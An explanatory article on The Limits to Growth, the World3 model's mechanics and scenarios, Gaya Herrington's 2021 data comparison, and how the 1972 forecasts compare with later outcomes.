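# The 2021 "Limits to Growth" Update and Its Collapse Forecast: What the World3 Model Claims and How Critics Have Contested It

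## What is The Limits to Growth, and what was the 2021 study?

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is a book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens about the long-term future of the world economy. They were part of a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that had built World3, a computer model in which population, industry, farming, natural resources and pollution affect one another. They used it to simulate possible paths for the world from 1900 to 2100. When they assumed that twentieth-century habits would continue, growth in the model continued for some decades after 2000 and was followed by a steep decline in industry, food and, later, population.

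Many people now know the book through a claim that spread in the summer of 2021, that MIT had predicted society would collapse by 2040. Fox News' *MIT model predicts end of society by 2040* is a typical version, and LADbible told readers that the MIT scientists had picked the year themselves. Gaya Herrington's new study, *Update to limits to growth*, prompted the claim. It compared four runs of the model with real-world data.

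Part of the claim is true. World3 did come from MIT, and several of its runs do end in collapse during this century. Herrington told Vice (*MIT Predicted in 1972 That Society Will Collapse This Century*) that in one of the runs she examined, a steep decline sets in around 2040. But MIT did not carry out the 2021 study, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) gave no date more exact than the next hundred years in its stated conclusions. The data also fitted a second run about equally well, and that run ends in a milder decline. In this literature, collapse means a steep fall in industrial output, food and population after a peak, not the end of society. Herrington told Vice that it "does not mean that humanity will cease to exist", and her own summary for the Club of Rome, *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), describes a world in which later generations are significantly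 worse off than earlier ones.

### The 1972 project and its later editions

The Club of Rome, which commissioned *The Limits to Growth*, grew out of a meeting in Rome in April 1968, where the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei brought together thirty scientists, economists, educators, industrialists and civil servants from ten countries. Four years later it was still an informal association of about seventy people, none of whom held public office. Its members believed that problems such as poverty, pollution, urban sprawl and inflation had become so entangled that institutions built to handle them one at a time could no longer cope. They set up a "Project on the Predicament of Mankind" to study these problems together.

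The project adopted its method, system dynamics, in the summer of 1970 at a two-week conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts. There Jay Forrester, the MIT professor who founded the field, showed the Club a rough first model of the whole world. System dynamics models how flows change quantities that accumulate, and how feedback and delays link those flows. MIT carried out the first phase of the project with money from the Volkswagen Foundation, and Dennis Meadows directed a team of seventeen people from six countries. Their model, World3, builds on Forrester's prototype. The team put the data and equations in a separate technical report and wrote *The Limits to Growth* for general readers.

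Meadows and colleagues drew three conclusions. First, if population, industry, pollution, food production and resource use kept growing as they had been, the planet would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most likely result was a fairly sudden, uncontrollable fall in population and industrial capacity. Second, people could change these trends and create a stable economy that met everyone's basic material needs and gave each person an equal chance to develop their abilities. Third, the sooner people began, the more likely they were to succeed.

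The first of these 1972 conclusions is a conditional forecast with a very wide window, and it is easy to misquote as stronger or weaker than it is. Without its opening "if", it becomes an unconditional prediction, which the authors did not intend. But it does call one outcome the most probable, a judgement about the real world that goes further than their later position. In *A Synopsis*, a summary of the 2004 edition, Meadows, Randers and Meadows wrote that World3 makes no predictions and serves to explore the system's broad tendencies.

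*The Limits to Growth* called its model imperfect, oversimplified and unfinished, but defended publishing it with an argument that still comes up in disputes over World3. Politicians and planners make decisions with long-term consequences every day, and they base them on some model, usually a vague one in their heads. In a written model, people can at least inspect the assumptions, and a computer can work out what follows from them without errors of logic. Its authors also expected that further revisions would leave their broad conclusions largely intact. That doesn't follow from the advantages of a written model, because a computer can also correctly work out the consequences of a wrong assumption.

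Two further editions followed, each with its own version of the model. For *Beyond the Limits* (1992), the authors recalibrated World3, adjusting its parameters to fit two more decades of data. They concluded that humanity had by then exceeded what the planet could sustain, whereas in 1972 they had thought there was still room to grow. *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* (2004) was published three years after Donella Meadows died, with ten new scenarios and a revised model called World3-03. The authors added variables for human welfare and the ecological footprint, a measure of the total burden that people place on the environment. They also made their assumptions about technical progress more generous. A scenario can therefore keep its name from one edition to the next while its numbers change. For instance, the technology scenario of 2004 is more optimistic than the one of 1972.

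### Where the 2021 study came from

The study began as Herrington's master's thesis in sustainability at Harvard Extension School, *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), published in March 2020 under her earlier surname. Her thesis director was Graham Turner, who had made the previous comparisons of World3 with data in 2008, 2012 and 2014. Each time, Turner had found that the world was tracking the business-as-usual scenario, in which resource depletion causes a collapse. Herrington expected to find the same but had to reject her hypothesis. One chapter of the thesis was already written as a journal article, in the first person plural with Turner as co-author, but the published version lists only Herrington.

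That version appeared online in the *Journal of Industrial Ecology* in November 2020 and then in the journal's June 2021 issue (volume 25), so some writers date the study to 2020 and others to 2021. The journal is linked to Yale, the thesis was written at Harvard, and the model came from MIT, so it is not surprising that reporters mixed up the three universities.

Herrington worked at the accounting and consulting firm KPMG at the time, and the firm posted the article on its website. But she did the research as a personal project, and Vice reported that KPMG had not commissioned it and did not necessarily share the views in it. She had little connection to MIT. She used a model that an MIT team had created half a century earlier, and in January 2019 she had one conversation at MIT with John Sterman, a system dynamics scholar. Herrington thanked him for nudging the research in the right direction.

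The study was therefore independent of KPMG and MIT. It was less independent of the *Limits to Growth* tradition, since Herrington was an adviser to the Club of Rome and Turner had supervised the work. These ties are no reason to doubt the numbers, which come from public databases and from formulas she printed in full, but the study was not done by outsiders with no prior interest in the model.

Herrington compared scenarios from the 2004 book with data for ten variables, including population, food per person and industrial output per person. She took the scenario curves from finished output on the book's CD-ROM and made no new forecast, so any date that people attach to the 2021 study comes from the 2004 runs.

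### The ideas behind the model

System dynamics models are built from stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down over time, and the flows that fill and drain them. A bank balance is a stock. Its value at the end of a year is its value at the start, plus the deposits and interest that flowed in, minus the withdrawals that flowed out. World3 treats population as a stock, with births and deaths as its flows. Industrial capital (factories, machines, vehicles) is another stock, which grows through investment and shrinks as equipment wears out. Long-lasting pollution and cultivated land are also stocks in the model.

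The size of a stock often affects its own flows, which creates a feedback loop. Meadows and colleagues explained this with a savings account. A deposit of $100 at 7 percent earns $7 in the first year, and the new balance of $107 earns $7.49 in the second. This is a positive feedback loop, in which a change leads to further change in the same direction, and it produces exponential growth. After *t* years the account holds 100 × 1.07^*t* dollars. The doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, or about ten years here. (The 70 comes from the natural logarithm of 2, which is about 0.69.) According to the 1972 book, world industrial output was growing at 7 percent a year in the mid-1960s and population at 2.1 percent in 1970, which gives doubling times of about 10 and 33 years.

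A negative feedback loop counteracts change. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on when a room cools and off when it is warm enough. Deaths also form a negative loop in a population. If 5 percent of people die each year and none are born, a population of 10,000 loses 500 people in the first year but only 475 in the second, because fewer are left. "Positive" and "negative" refer only to whether a loop reinforces or counteracts a change, so an unwelcome spiral of rising wages and prices is still a positive loop.

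Feedback loops take time to act, and the delay can do damage. Someone under a slow shower turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, turns it further, and a few seconds later gets water that is too hot. The delays in World3 last years or decades. A power station takes several years to build. Children take about twenty years to become parents, so a population keeps growing for a generation after couples decide to have fewer children.

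Exponential growth makes delay more dangerous because the last stretch before a limit goes by quickly. The 1972 book illustrates this with a French children's riddle. A water lily doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in thirty days. The owner decides to cut it back when it covers half the pond, which happens on day twenty-nine, leaving one day to act. On day twenty-five the plant still covers only about 3 percent of the water, and few owners would be worried enough to act then.

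Overshoot is growth past the level that the environment can sustain. In the 2004 synopsis, Meadows, Randers and Meadows traced it to the same three causes at every scale: fast growth, a limit, and a late or mistaken response to that limit. A family whose spending rises every year can overshoot its income in this way, and nothing seems wrong at first because savings cover the gap. Overshoot can last only as long as the reserves it draws on.

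The correction can be a soft landing, in which the family notices early and trims its budget, or a collapse, a term that comes from ecology. Branderhorst described collapse in three phases. A population grows to the number that its surroundings can support, exceeds that number for a time while the death rate climbs, and then declines faster than it grew. For example, if boats keep catching more fish than the fish can replace, the catch may hold up for years and then drop almost to nothing because the fish that should have bred are gone. The synopsis cites the North Atlantic cod fishery, which people had worked sustainably for hundreds of years before it collapsed.

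A scenario is one run of the model under a stated set of assumptions. A couple who work out next year's budget twice, once with two salaries and once with one, have made two scenarios without forecasting that either of them will lose a job.

### The four scenarios

Herrington chose four of the ten scenarios in the 2004 book. In business as usual (BAU), which *The Limits to Growth* called the standard run in 1972, historical patterns continue until the growing cost of extracting scarce resources leaves too little capital for the rest of the economy. Industry, food and finally population then fall. BAU2 has the same assumptions but twice the non-renewable resources, so industry grows for about twenty years longer, until pollution ruins harvests and health and causes the collapse. Comprehensive technology (CT) adds exceptionally fast technical progress to BAU2 and ends in a moderate decline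 because the technologies become too expensive. Stabilized world (SW) combines that technology with a deliberate shift away from industrial growth and towards small families, health and education. Its population levels off and welfare stays high.

In the 2004 version of SW, the world begins to change course in 2002, almost two decades before Herrington made her comparison.

Herrington found that the data lay fairly close to all four scenarios for most variables. BAU2 and CT were the closest most often, and SW the least often. Growth stops in both BAU2 and CT within a decade or so of 2020, a point on which she was firm, but only BAU2 goes on to collapse. Since these two scenarios hardly differ before 2020, she could not tell from the data available in 2019 which one the world was following, and she left open whether collapse would occur.

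## How does the World3 model produce a collapse?

In World3, a collapse begins when industry can no longer replace its machines as fast as they wear out. This commonly happens because resources become so hard to extract that extraction ties up much of the world's machinery, or because pollution ruins so much farmland that food production absorbs goods that would otherwise have become new machines. The decline comes from fairly simple rules acting together, not from an equation that sets a date for collapse. A pocket calculator is enough to follow the most important rules.

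Two re-creations of World3 make its equations easy to look up. WorldDynamics, an open-source program, lists the 149 numbered equations of the 1974 technical report and their tables. Wolfram's *World3*, part of a library for simulation software, reproduces World3-03, the version that Herrington used. Its author translated the model equation by equation from an uncommented file that Dennis Meadows supplied. Below, the tables come from the 1974 version and most of the constants from World3-03.

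### The five sectors

World3 divides the population into people aged 0–14, 15–44, 45–64, and 65 and over. Births add to the youngest group, ageing moves people from each group to the next, and deaths reduce them all. Death rates depend on life expectancy, which the model calculates by multiplying a base of 28 years by factors for food, health services, pollution and crowding. If food per person is twice the subsistence level, the food factor is 1.2. Health services worth $40 per person a year give a factor of 1.6. Leaving out pollution and crowding, life expectancy is then 28 × 1.2 × 1.6, or about 54 years, close to the world average of 53 that Meadows and colleagues gave in 1972. The food factor is 1 at subsistence and shrinks in proportion below it, so halving food per person from the subsistence level halves life expectancy.

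Births depend on the number of people aged 15 to 44 and on their fertility, which tends to fall as industrial output per person rises. Meadows and colleagues reasoned that in an industrial society children contribute less work to the family and cost more to bring up. Better services also give parents access to birth control. Family size takes about 20 years to adjust to a change in income. If industrial output per person falls, people eventually want more children again.

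Besides industrial capital, the capital sector has a stock of service capital, such as schools, hospitals and houses, which improves health and lowers fertility. Both grow through investment and shrink as capital wears out. In World3-03, industrial capital lasts 14 years on average and service capital lasts 20.

Agriculture has stocks of arable land, soil fertility, and inputs such as fertiliser and machinery. Food output is the yield per hectare times the area of land, minus allowances for unharvested land and processing losses. Investment can raise output by clearing new land or using more inputs, but both bring diminishing returns. Clearing a hectare costs $1,500 when half the potential farmland is still unused, and $7,400 when only a tenth is. The first $40 of inputs per hectare a year triples the yield, but multiplying it by ten takes $1,000. Erosion and expanding cities remove farmland,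 and very intensive farming speeds up erosion.

World3 treats non-renewable resources as a single stock of the minerals and fossil fuels that industry needs and that nature cannot replace within the model's 200 years. Critics object to adding such different materials together. In BAU the stock starts at one trillion tons in 1900, and nothing refills it. Annual use equals population times use per person. Use per person rises steeply with industrial output per person, then levels off at about seven times the 1970 world average, or roughly what the average American used that year.

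Persistent pollution is also a single stock, made up of long-lived substances that spread around the world, such as lead, mercury, stable pesticides and radioactive isotopes. Industry and agriculture add to it, and natural processes gradually make it harmless. The pollution shortens lives and reduces soil fertility.

### What drives growth and what slows it

Two positive feedback loops produce the growth in World3. A larger population has more children, and more industrial capital produces more goods, some of which become new capital. Deaths and depreciation form negative loops that counteract this growth. Up to 1970, births exceeded deaths and investment exceeded depreciation, so population and capital grew exponentially in the model, as they had in reality.

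The rest of the model determines how long growth can continue. A growing population has less food per person unless farmers produce more, and hunger raises the death rate. Growing industry uses up resources, which makes capital less productive. Industry also releases pollution that harms crops and health. Most of these effects are weak far from the world's limits and strong near them, because the tables that link the variables describe curves rather than straight lines.

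Restraining only one of the two growth loops isn't enough to prevent a collapse. In one of the 1972 team's runs, births equalled deaths from 1975 while capital could still grow. Industrial output per person grew even faster, and resource depletion still ended the growth.

Some negative loops also shift a problem from one sector to another. If food runs short, the model moves industrial goods into agriculture, which raises the harvest but reduces investment in industry. This is part of what Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, meant by treating the economy as a complete system. A remedy for one sector is usually easy to find, but it has side effects in others, and several sectors may need remedies at once.

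### How resource depletion stops industry

The central equation of the capital sector is

industrial output = industrial capital × (1 − share of capital used to obtain resources) × utilisation ÷ capital-output ratio

The capital-output ratio is the amount of capital needed to produce one unit of goods a year. Wolfram's *Industrial_Investment* gives this ratio as 3 and the average lifetime of industrial capital as 14 years. Utilisation is the fraction of capital that has workers to run it. It stays at 1 unless there are more jobs than workers, so a simple example can leave it out. The remaining term is the share of capital used to obtain resources. This capital, which includes mines, wells and refineries, cannot make other goods at the same time.

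That share stays at 5% as long as at least 60% of the original resources remain in the ground. It then rises to 10% when half is left, 20% at two fifths, 50% at three tenths and 70% at one fifth. According to Turner, the modellers based this curve on evidence such as the cost of exploring for oil in the United States, and kept the early part flat to allow for improvements in discovery and extraction. The reasoning is that companies mine the richest and most accessible deposits first. Technology can make up for the poorer ores for a while, but after that each ton takes more and more equipment.

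Meadows and colleagues showed the same pattern in a separate, more detailed simulation of chromium. Its cost stays low at first, despite exponential growth in consumption, because mining technology keeps improving. Later the cost rises and consumption falls, reaching zero after 125 years, by which time other materials have taken over 60% of chromium's original uses. The 1972 team therefore did consider substitution for a single metal. World3 allows more substitution in one respect, because materials within its single stock can replace one another freely, but nothing outside the stock can replace it.

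The model allocates 43% of industrial output to consumption. The shares for agriculture and services depend on how far food and services per person fall short of what people expect at their level of income. The remainder is invested in new industrial capital. If food and services exactly match expectations, agriculture and services get 10% each, which leaves 37% for investment.

Suppose the world has 100 units of industrial capital and reinvests 35% of its output, an illustrative figure close to the 37% above. With 5% of the capital diverted to obtaining resources, output is 100 × 0.95 ÷ 3, or about 31.7 units a year. Investment is 35% of that, about 11 units. Since capital lasts 14 years, about 7 units wear out each year (100 ÷ 14), and the stock grows by almost 4%. With 50% diverted, output is 16.7 units and investment is less than 6. About 7 units still wear out, so the stock shrinks.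 The table shows the values in between.

| Resources remaining | Capital diverted | Output | Investment | Depreciation | Change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 5% | 31.7 | 11.1 | 7.1 | +3.9 |
| 50% | 10% | 30.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | +3.4 |
| 40% | 20% | 26.7 | 9.3 | 7.1 | +2.2 |
| 34% | 39% | 20.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 30% | 50% | 16.7 | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.3 |
| 20% | 70% | 10.0 | 3.5 | 7.1 | −3.6 |

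The break-even point is where investment equals depreciation. If *s* is the diverted share, then 0.35 × (1 − *s*) ÷ 3 = 1 ÷ 14. This gives 1 − *s* = 0.61, so *s* is about 39%. The amount of capital cancels out, so the break-even share is the same for a large industry as for a small one. The model reaches this share when about a third of the original resources still remains.

Growth turns to decline quickly because resource use is highest just as the curve becomes steep. Meadows and colleagues assumed that in 1970 the world had enough resources for 250 years at that year's rate of use, and that 95% of the original stock was left. If use then grew by 4% a year, the diverted share would stay at 5% for about 39 years, then climb to the break-even point in only 12 more. This is simple arithmetic rather than a run of the model, in which use does not grow at a steady rate, but it shows why four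 decades of smooth growth would give little warning of the change in the fifth.

Industrial output starts to fall before capital does, while companies are still building more factories than they close. As the remaining resources drop from 50% to 34%, the output from each unit of capital falls by about a third. In the same arithmetic, this takes around seven years, during which capital grows by perhaps 15%, too little to make up the loss.

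The decline is made worse by the rule that industry gets what is left over. Falling industrial output means less fertiliser and machinery, so food per person drops and agriculture takes a larger share of output. If food falls to half of what people expect, agriculture's share doubles to 20% and investment drops from 37% to 27%. The break-even point then moves from about 42% of capital diverted to about 21%, so a world that could have coped with the extraction costs alone cannot cope with a food shortage as well. Consumption stays at 43% because people in BAU do not cut it to protect industry.

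After the break-even point, the investment loop runs in reverse. Less capital produces less output, which leaves less to invest, so capital shrinks further the following year. Services and agriculture also decline because they have come to depend on industrial goods. Population keeps rising for a while because births respond slowly. It falls only when lack of food and health care pushes the death rate above the birth rate. Meadows and colleagues described this sequence for the standard run of 1972.

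Several assumptions together produce this result. The finite stock guarantees that extraction costs will eventually rise, and the shape of the curve makes them rise late and steeply. The constant capital-output ratio means that industry gets no better at turning capital into goods, so nothing offsets the diversion. The leftover rule concentrates the damage on investment. In the arithmetic above, doubling the original resource stock delays the break-even point by only 17 years, about the time that use takes to double at 4% a year.

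### How pollution causes a collapse when resources are plentiful

In 1972, Meadows and colleagues doubled the resources assumed in the model to check whether their original estimate caused the collapse. The run still ended in collapse, and BAU2 is a later version of it.

BAU2 doubles the resources in BAU and also makes extraction much cheaper, a fairly optimistic assumption that the name "business as usual 2" doesn't indicate. In Wolfram's *Scenario_2*, a second cost curve replaces the original from 2002 onwards and keeps the diverted share at 5% until only a fifth of the doubled stock remains. With the numbers from the worked example, industry breaks even when about 7% of the resources are left, compared with 34% on the old curve. It can therefore use nearly three times as many tons as in BAU before extraction costs alone make it shrink.

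If resources no longer limit growth, industry and agriculture keep releasing more pollution. Industrial pollution rises with total resource use, and agricultural pollution rises with the amount of inputs spread on the land. In World3, these emissions take an average of 20 years to reach the places where they do damage, much as a pesticide may take years to pass from fields into rivers and then into fish. If emissions grow by 4% a year, they roughly double in that time. When the first serious damage appears, pollution is therefore being released at about twice the rate at which it is arriving, and the pollution already released would keep arriving even if all emissions stopped.

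In World3, nature removes pollution more slowly as the amount increases. Half of the pollution disappears in 1.5 years at the 1970 level, in 3 years at 26 times that level, and in 7.5 years at 101 times. Slower removal lets pollution build up further, which slows removal again, creating a positive feedback loop. Meadows and colleagues described this as overloading the environment's capacity to absorb waste.

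In World3, pollution damages soil far more readily than it harms people directly, so for a long time it kills mostly by reducing harvests. At 20 times the 1970 level of pollution, land loses 30% of its fertility a year, while life expectancy is only 3% lower than it would be in a clean environment. The direct effect on health becomes severe only at much higher levels, lowering life expectancy by 15% at 50 times the 1970 level and by 80% at 100 times.

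Soil can recover, and it does so faster if farmers spend money on maintaining it. But they spend less on maintenance when food is scarce, because they put everything into the next crop. The neglected soil then produces less food, which makes the shortage worse. One can calculate from the model's tables how far fertility would fall if pollution stayed at ten times its 1970 level. It would settle at about 77% of its natural value if people had twice the food they need to subsist, 56% if they had just enough, and 43% if they had half of what they need.

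Falling harvests then shrink industry because, as before, it can reinvest only the output left over from other uses. Even with just 5% of capital diverted to resources, industry must reinvest about 23% of its output to replace what wears out. Consumption takes 43%, and services take 10% if they match expectations, which leaves at most 24% for agriculture. The model gives agriculture more than this once food per person falls below about 40% of what people expect, so industry shrinks even though plenty of resources remain. Wolfram's description of the scenario attributes the end of growth to rising extraction costs. That is hard to reconcile with the accompanying cost curve, which stays flat until four fifths of the resources are gone, and Herrington classifies the run as a pollution collapse.

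The evidence for the steps in this sequence is uneven. It is well established that some pollutants persist, spread and take years to do harm, but how strongly a worldwide mixture of them affects life expectancy was, in the words of the 1972 book, "almost totally unknown". Meadows and colleagues tried several curves, found that the choice made little difference to the overall pattern, and used one they considered conservative. This was reasonable, but it is stronger evidence that the pattern is robust than it is for any particular level of deaths.

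### Why growth overshoots instead of levelling off

Meadows and colleagues sketched several ways a growing population can behave as it approaches a limit. It may slow its growth in time and settle below the limit. It may overshoot the limit and then drop back, either once or in repeated swings. Or it may overshoot the limit and lower it in the process, as deer do when they have no predators and graze a hillside until the soil washes away. World3 produces this last outcome under business as usual.

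Growth can level off smoothly only if people notice the limit early and react quickly, and the limit stays fixed. None of these conditions holds in BAU or BAU2. The warning comes late, since extraction costs stay flat for decades and pollution takes 20 years to do its damage. There are further 20-year delays before health services affect life expectancy, before parents believe that their children will survive, and before family size adjusts to income. The limits also move, because resources only decline, and pollution and erosion reduce the land's ability to grow food. Turner stressed that the severity of a collapse depends heavily on whether land and other resources recover faster than the economy degrades them.

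Delays matter less in the resource collapse than in the pollution collapse. A non-renewable resource cannot support even a constant level of industry forever, so levelling off at the peak would only postpone the problem. The postponement could still be long, and a society that used it to reduce its need for the resource might avoid a collapse. Levelling off early enough would solve the pollution problem, because natural processes would keep up with emissions, so in that case the delay determines whether the world stabilises or collapses.

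No one in the model plans for future shortages, either. A real mining company that foresaw a shortage might hold back some of its ore to sell later at a higher price, and its customers might look for substitutes. World3 has no explicit prices to encourage this, an omission that many economists regard as its main flaw. Investment follows the leftover rule until the shortage arrives. With 5% of capital diverted, industry grows whenever more than 23% of output is left over, and no rule stops its growth at a level that the planet can sustain.

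World3 has optional rules that limit industrial growth and family size, but the business-as-usual scenarios do not use them. One rule sets a target for industrial output per person. After a chosen date, once output per person is 20% above the target, consumption takes 73% of output instead of 43%, and too little remains for industry to expand. The other rule reduces the desired number of children to two. In BAU2, both rules are set to start in the year 4000, long after the run has finished. Of Herrington's four scenarios, only SW limits both families and industry. Overshoot in World3 therefore results from the rules for investment and childbearing as well as from the physical limits, which is why *The Limits to Growth* argued that a change in social goals could prevent it.

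### What changed in the 2004 version

World3-03 keeps the structure described so far. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel et al., 2023) lists an adaptive technology sector among the model's additions, along with the human welfare index and the ecological footprint. Of these three, only the technology sector affects how a run turns out.

The 1972 model has no single variable for technology, so the team could represent better technology only by changing individual numbers from a chosen year onwards. In the technology scenario of that time, as Turner describes it, pollution from production falls to a quarter of its 1970 level, industry recycles 75% of its materials and farmland yields twice as much. These improvements happen all at once, whether or not the modelled world needs them.

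In World3-03, technology can respond to conditions. In Wolfram's *Scenario_3*, for example, the model compares pollution with a desired level, set at 1.2 times the 1970 level. If pollution is higher, new technology reduces the emissions from each unit of production by up to 4% a year from 2002 onwards. Development and adoption take 20 years, so the improvement is gradual and may come too late. Similar mechanisms can reduce resource use and raise crop yields. The CT scenario uses all three mechanisms. BAU2 sets their rates to zero, so its collapse occurs without any of this additional technology.

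The three kinds of technology in World3-03 also raise the capital-output ratio, so a cleaner and more efficient factory needs more capital to produce the same goods. In the worked example, with 5% of capital diverted and 35% of output reinvested, industry can just maintain itself at a ratio of about 4.7. Above that ratio it shrinks, even if resources are plentiful and the air is clean. CT can therefore avoid both kinds of collapse described above and still end in a moderate decline.

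The human welfare index resembles the United Nations Human Development Index and combines life expectancy, education and income. The ecological footprint adds up the land needed for growing food, building and absorbing pollution. The model calculates both from its other variables, and neither affects those variables.

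## What did the 1972 report predict, and has any of it already failed?

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) mainly forecast that growth would end within a hundred years if trends did not change. That forecast cannot have failed yet, because its deadline is 2072, but some more specific figures have. In the 1974 technical report, world population peaks at about 7 billion in 2030, but the actual population passed 7 billion in 2011 and 8 billion in 2022. The 1972 book also has a table of how long the known reserves of 19 minerals and fuels would last. About half of those reserves would have run out before 2000, but supplies continued. How serious these misses are depends partly on whether the authors meant the figures as forecasts.

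### The twelve runs

Meadows and colleagues published twelve runs of World3. In the first, the standard run, people keep behaving as they had up to 1970. In the next six, the team tries to keep growth going with larger resources or better technology, usually by removing whatever had stopped it before. In the last five, people limit growth on purpose. New policies start in 1975 unless the table gives another date.

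| Run | What the team changed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (standard run) | Resource depletion ends growth |
| 2 | Twice the resources | Pollution ends growth |
| 3 | Run 2, with a quarter of the resource use per unit of output | Pollution ends growth |
| 4 | Run 3, with a quarter of the pollution per unit of output | Food shortage ends growth |
| 5 | Run 4, with twice the yield per hectare | Pollution ends growth |
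| 6 | Run 4, with perfect birth control | Food shortage ends growth, about 20 years later than in run 4 |
| 7 | Run 4, with both higher yields and birth control | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution end growth together |
| 8 | Run 1, with births equal to deaths | Resource depletion ends industrial growth |
| 9 | Run 8, with constant industrial capital from 1985 | Stable for a time, then resource shortages cut output |
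| 10 | Births equal to deaths, constant capital from 1990, cleaner technology, more services and fewer goods | Stable |
| 11 | Run 10, with voluntary two-child families and a gentler brake on industry | Stable, but with more people and less for each |
| 12 | Run 11, started in 2000 | High pollution and severe resource depletion |

In the seven runs without deliberate limits, growth always ends in collapse before 2100. In the fifth, higher crop yields undo the benefit of cleaner industry. They let the economy grow until the average person in the world briefly has nearly as many industrial goods as an American had in 1970. By then industry is making four times as much as before, which cancels out the fourfold cut in pollution per unit of output.

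These results depend heavily on the model treating technology as a set of one-off improvements while allowing population and industry to keep growing exponentially. Output growing at 4% a year quadruples in about 35 years, which cancels out any fourfold saving. Further one-off savings add decades, but growth eventually overtakes them too. The runs therefore show that a handful of one-off improvements cannot support endless exponential growth, which is close to a mathematical certainty. They do not test what would happen if technology kept improving every year. Meadows and colleagues thought their assumptions were generous, calling the doubled resources and the recycling "more optimistic than realistic".

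The tenth run is the most comfortable, with a population only slightly larger than that of the early 1970s, a life expectancy of nearly 70, and an average income about equal to what Europeans earned at the time. The team produced this result by setting births equal to deaths, a mathematically simple rule that they admitted was socially complicated. The eleventh run replaces this rule with perfect birth control and a desired family size of two, and population grows much further before it levels off. The twelfth run delays the same policies by 25 years, and in those years it uses about as many resources as the eleventh run uses in 125.

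Later comparisons with data have focused on a few of these runs. Turner used the first run as the "business as usual" scenario, the seventh as "comprehensive technology" and the eleventh as "stabilized world".

### The dates in the standard run

The graphs in the 1972 book have no vertical scales, and the team deliberately kept the time axis vague because they knew the values only approximately. The technical report gives numbers for its version of the standard run. Population reaches 6 billion in 2000 and peaks at 7 billion in 2030. Industrial output and food per person both peak in 2015. Persistent pollution peaks in 2035 at 11 times its 1970s level. Most of the world never becomes rich in this run, since industrial output per person reaches only $375 a year in the money of the time, about 60% above the 1970 world average and less than a quarter of the 1970 American figure.

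World3's population figure for 2000 was very close to the United Nations estimate of about 6.1 billion. It was more accurate than the main text of the 1972 book, which twice mentions 7 billion people by 2000. Extending the growth of the time gives a number close to 7 billion, since 3.6 billion people increasing by 2.1% a year become 6.7 billion after 30 years, and the growth rate had been rising. But the rate soon began to fall. World3 allows for this because families in the model have fewer children as they become richer.

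The population peak was much less accurate. The world already has over a billion more people than at the standard run's peak, and the number is still rising. The Club of Rome's *People and Planet* (2023), which uses a newer model, puts the peak far higher and later, at 8.6 billion around 2050, if the world economy develops much as it has for the past 50 years. The United Nations expects more people than that. Population could still, in principle, begin to fall in 2030, but from a much larger total than in the standard run.

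The peaks predicted for 2015 in industrial output and food per person were also too early, since both were higher at the end of that decade. If a peak followed soon afterwards, an error of a few years would be small for a forecast made more than four decades earlier. If no peak comes, the model was wrong about something more important than the date. The predicted pollution peak is still in the future, and nobody directly measures the model's mixture of long-lived pollutants.

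Later versions of World3 moved the dates. According to Branderhorst (2020), welfare in the 2004 version of BAU stops improving around 2020 and the collapse starts around 2030. The 2040 date in the 2021 headlines also comes from the 2004 runs.

A separate warning about farmland did worse than the standard run. Meadows and colleagues wrote that there would be a "desperate land shortage before the year 2000" if population growth and the land needed per person stayed the same. They counted 3.2 billion hectares of potential farmland and assumed that each person needed 0.4 hectares for food, and that each additional person took another 0.08 hectares for houses and roads. On these figures, land would run short at a population of about 7.3 billion. The world reached that number in the mid-2010s without using up its farmland, because farmers were growing far more on each hectare. Meadows and colleagues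 had considered this possibility and calculated that each doubling of yields would postpone the shortage by about 30 years. Since its condition did not hold, the warning was not strictly false, but it was not much use as a guide to the year 2000.

### Did the authors make predictions?

Meadows and colleagues wrote that their runs were predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word". They wanted World3 to show whether the world economy would level off, swing up and down or collapse. They said they would have needed a far more complicated model and better data to forecast the population of 1993 to within a few percent. They illustrated the difference with a ball thrown straight up. Anyone who throws it knows that it will slow down, stop and fall, but predicting how high it will go or exactly where it will land requires precise information about the throw, the ball and the wind.

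*The Limits to Growth* warned several times that none of its runs was a prediction and that the exact timing of events in the standard run was "not meaningful". It considered the steep declines that made the book famous the least reliable part of the graphs, because people would change their habits as incomes fell and World3 has no rules for such changes. It treated each run as valid only up to the point where growth stops.

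The same book also states firmly that, without a major change in the system, population and industrial growth "will certainly stop within the next century". Its first conclusion called a sudden decline the most probable result. The technical report described the standard run as the most likely behaviour of the system if industrialisation continued much as before. Critics at the time objected that the equations for the biological effects of pollution rested largely on opinion. Meadows replied that the numbers were good because the model matched the trends from 1900 to 1970, according to Creative Computing's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976). That defence is hard to reconcile with the claim that the numbers hardly matter.

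As that headline suggests, readers took the hundred-year limit as a forecast. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) still summarised the model as predicting that civilisation had less than a century left before it collapsed.

The disclaimers and the hundred-year limit are partly compatible, since one can be sure that a collapse will come within a century without knowing the year. But the limit is still a claim about time, and *The Limits to Growth* accepted that different numbers could change the date of a collapse. The report's confidence rested on the argument that, with exponential growth, changing the numbers moves the date only slightly, so that even doubling the resources would delay collapse by only a couple of decades. The report also said that its model used optimistic values wherever there was doubt and left out wars and epidemics.

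This argument is sound only if growth stays exponential and the limits stay fixed. The standard run's 250-year supply of resources would last 60 years if use grew by 4% a year, but 125 years if it grew by 1%. A lasting slowdown can therefore delay the end of growth beyond the hundred years, and so can technology that keeps pushing the limits back. The runs give good reason to expect trouble if exponential growth continues, but much less reason to say that growth will "certainly" end within that time.

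The condition attached to the forecast also makes it harder to refute. If growth is still going on in 2072, a defender can say that the system changed and the forecast never applied. Population growth has already slowed from about 2% a year to less than 1%. That alone does not break the condition, since birth rates also fall in the standard run, but *The Limits to Growth* does not define how large a change would count as major. Its conclusion is best read as a real forecast with a long deadline and a loosely defined exception.

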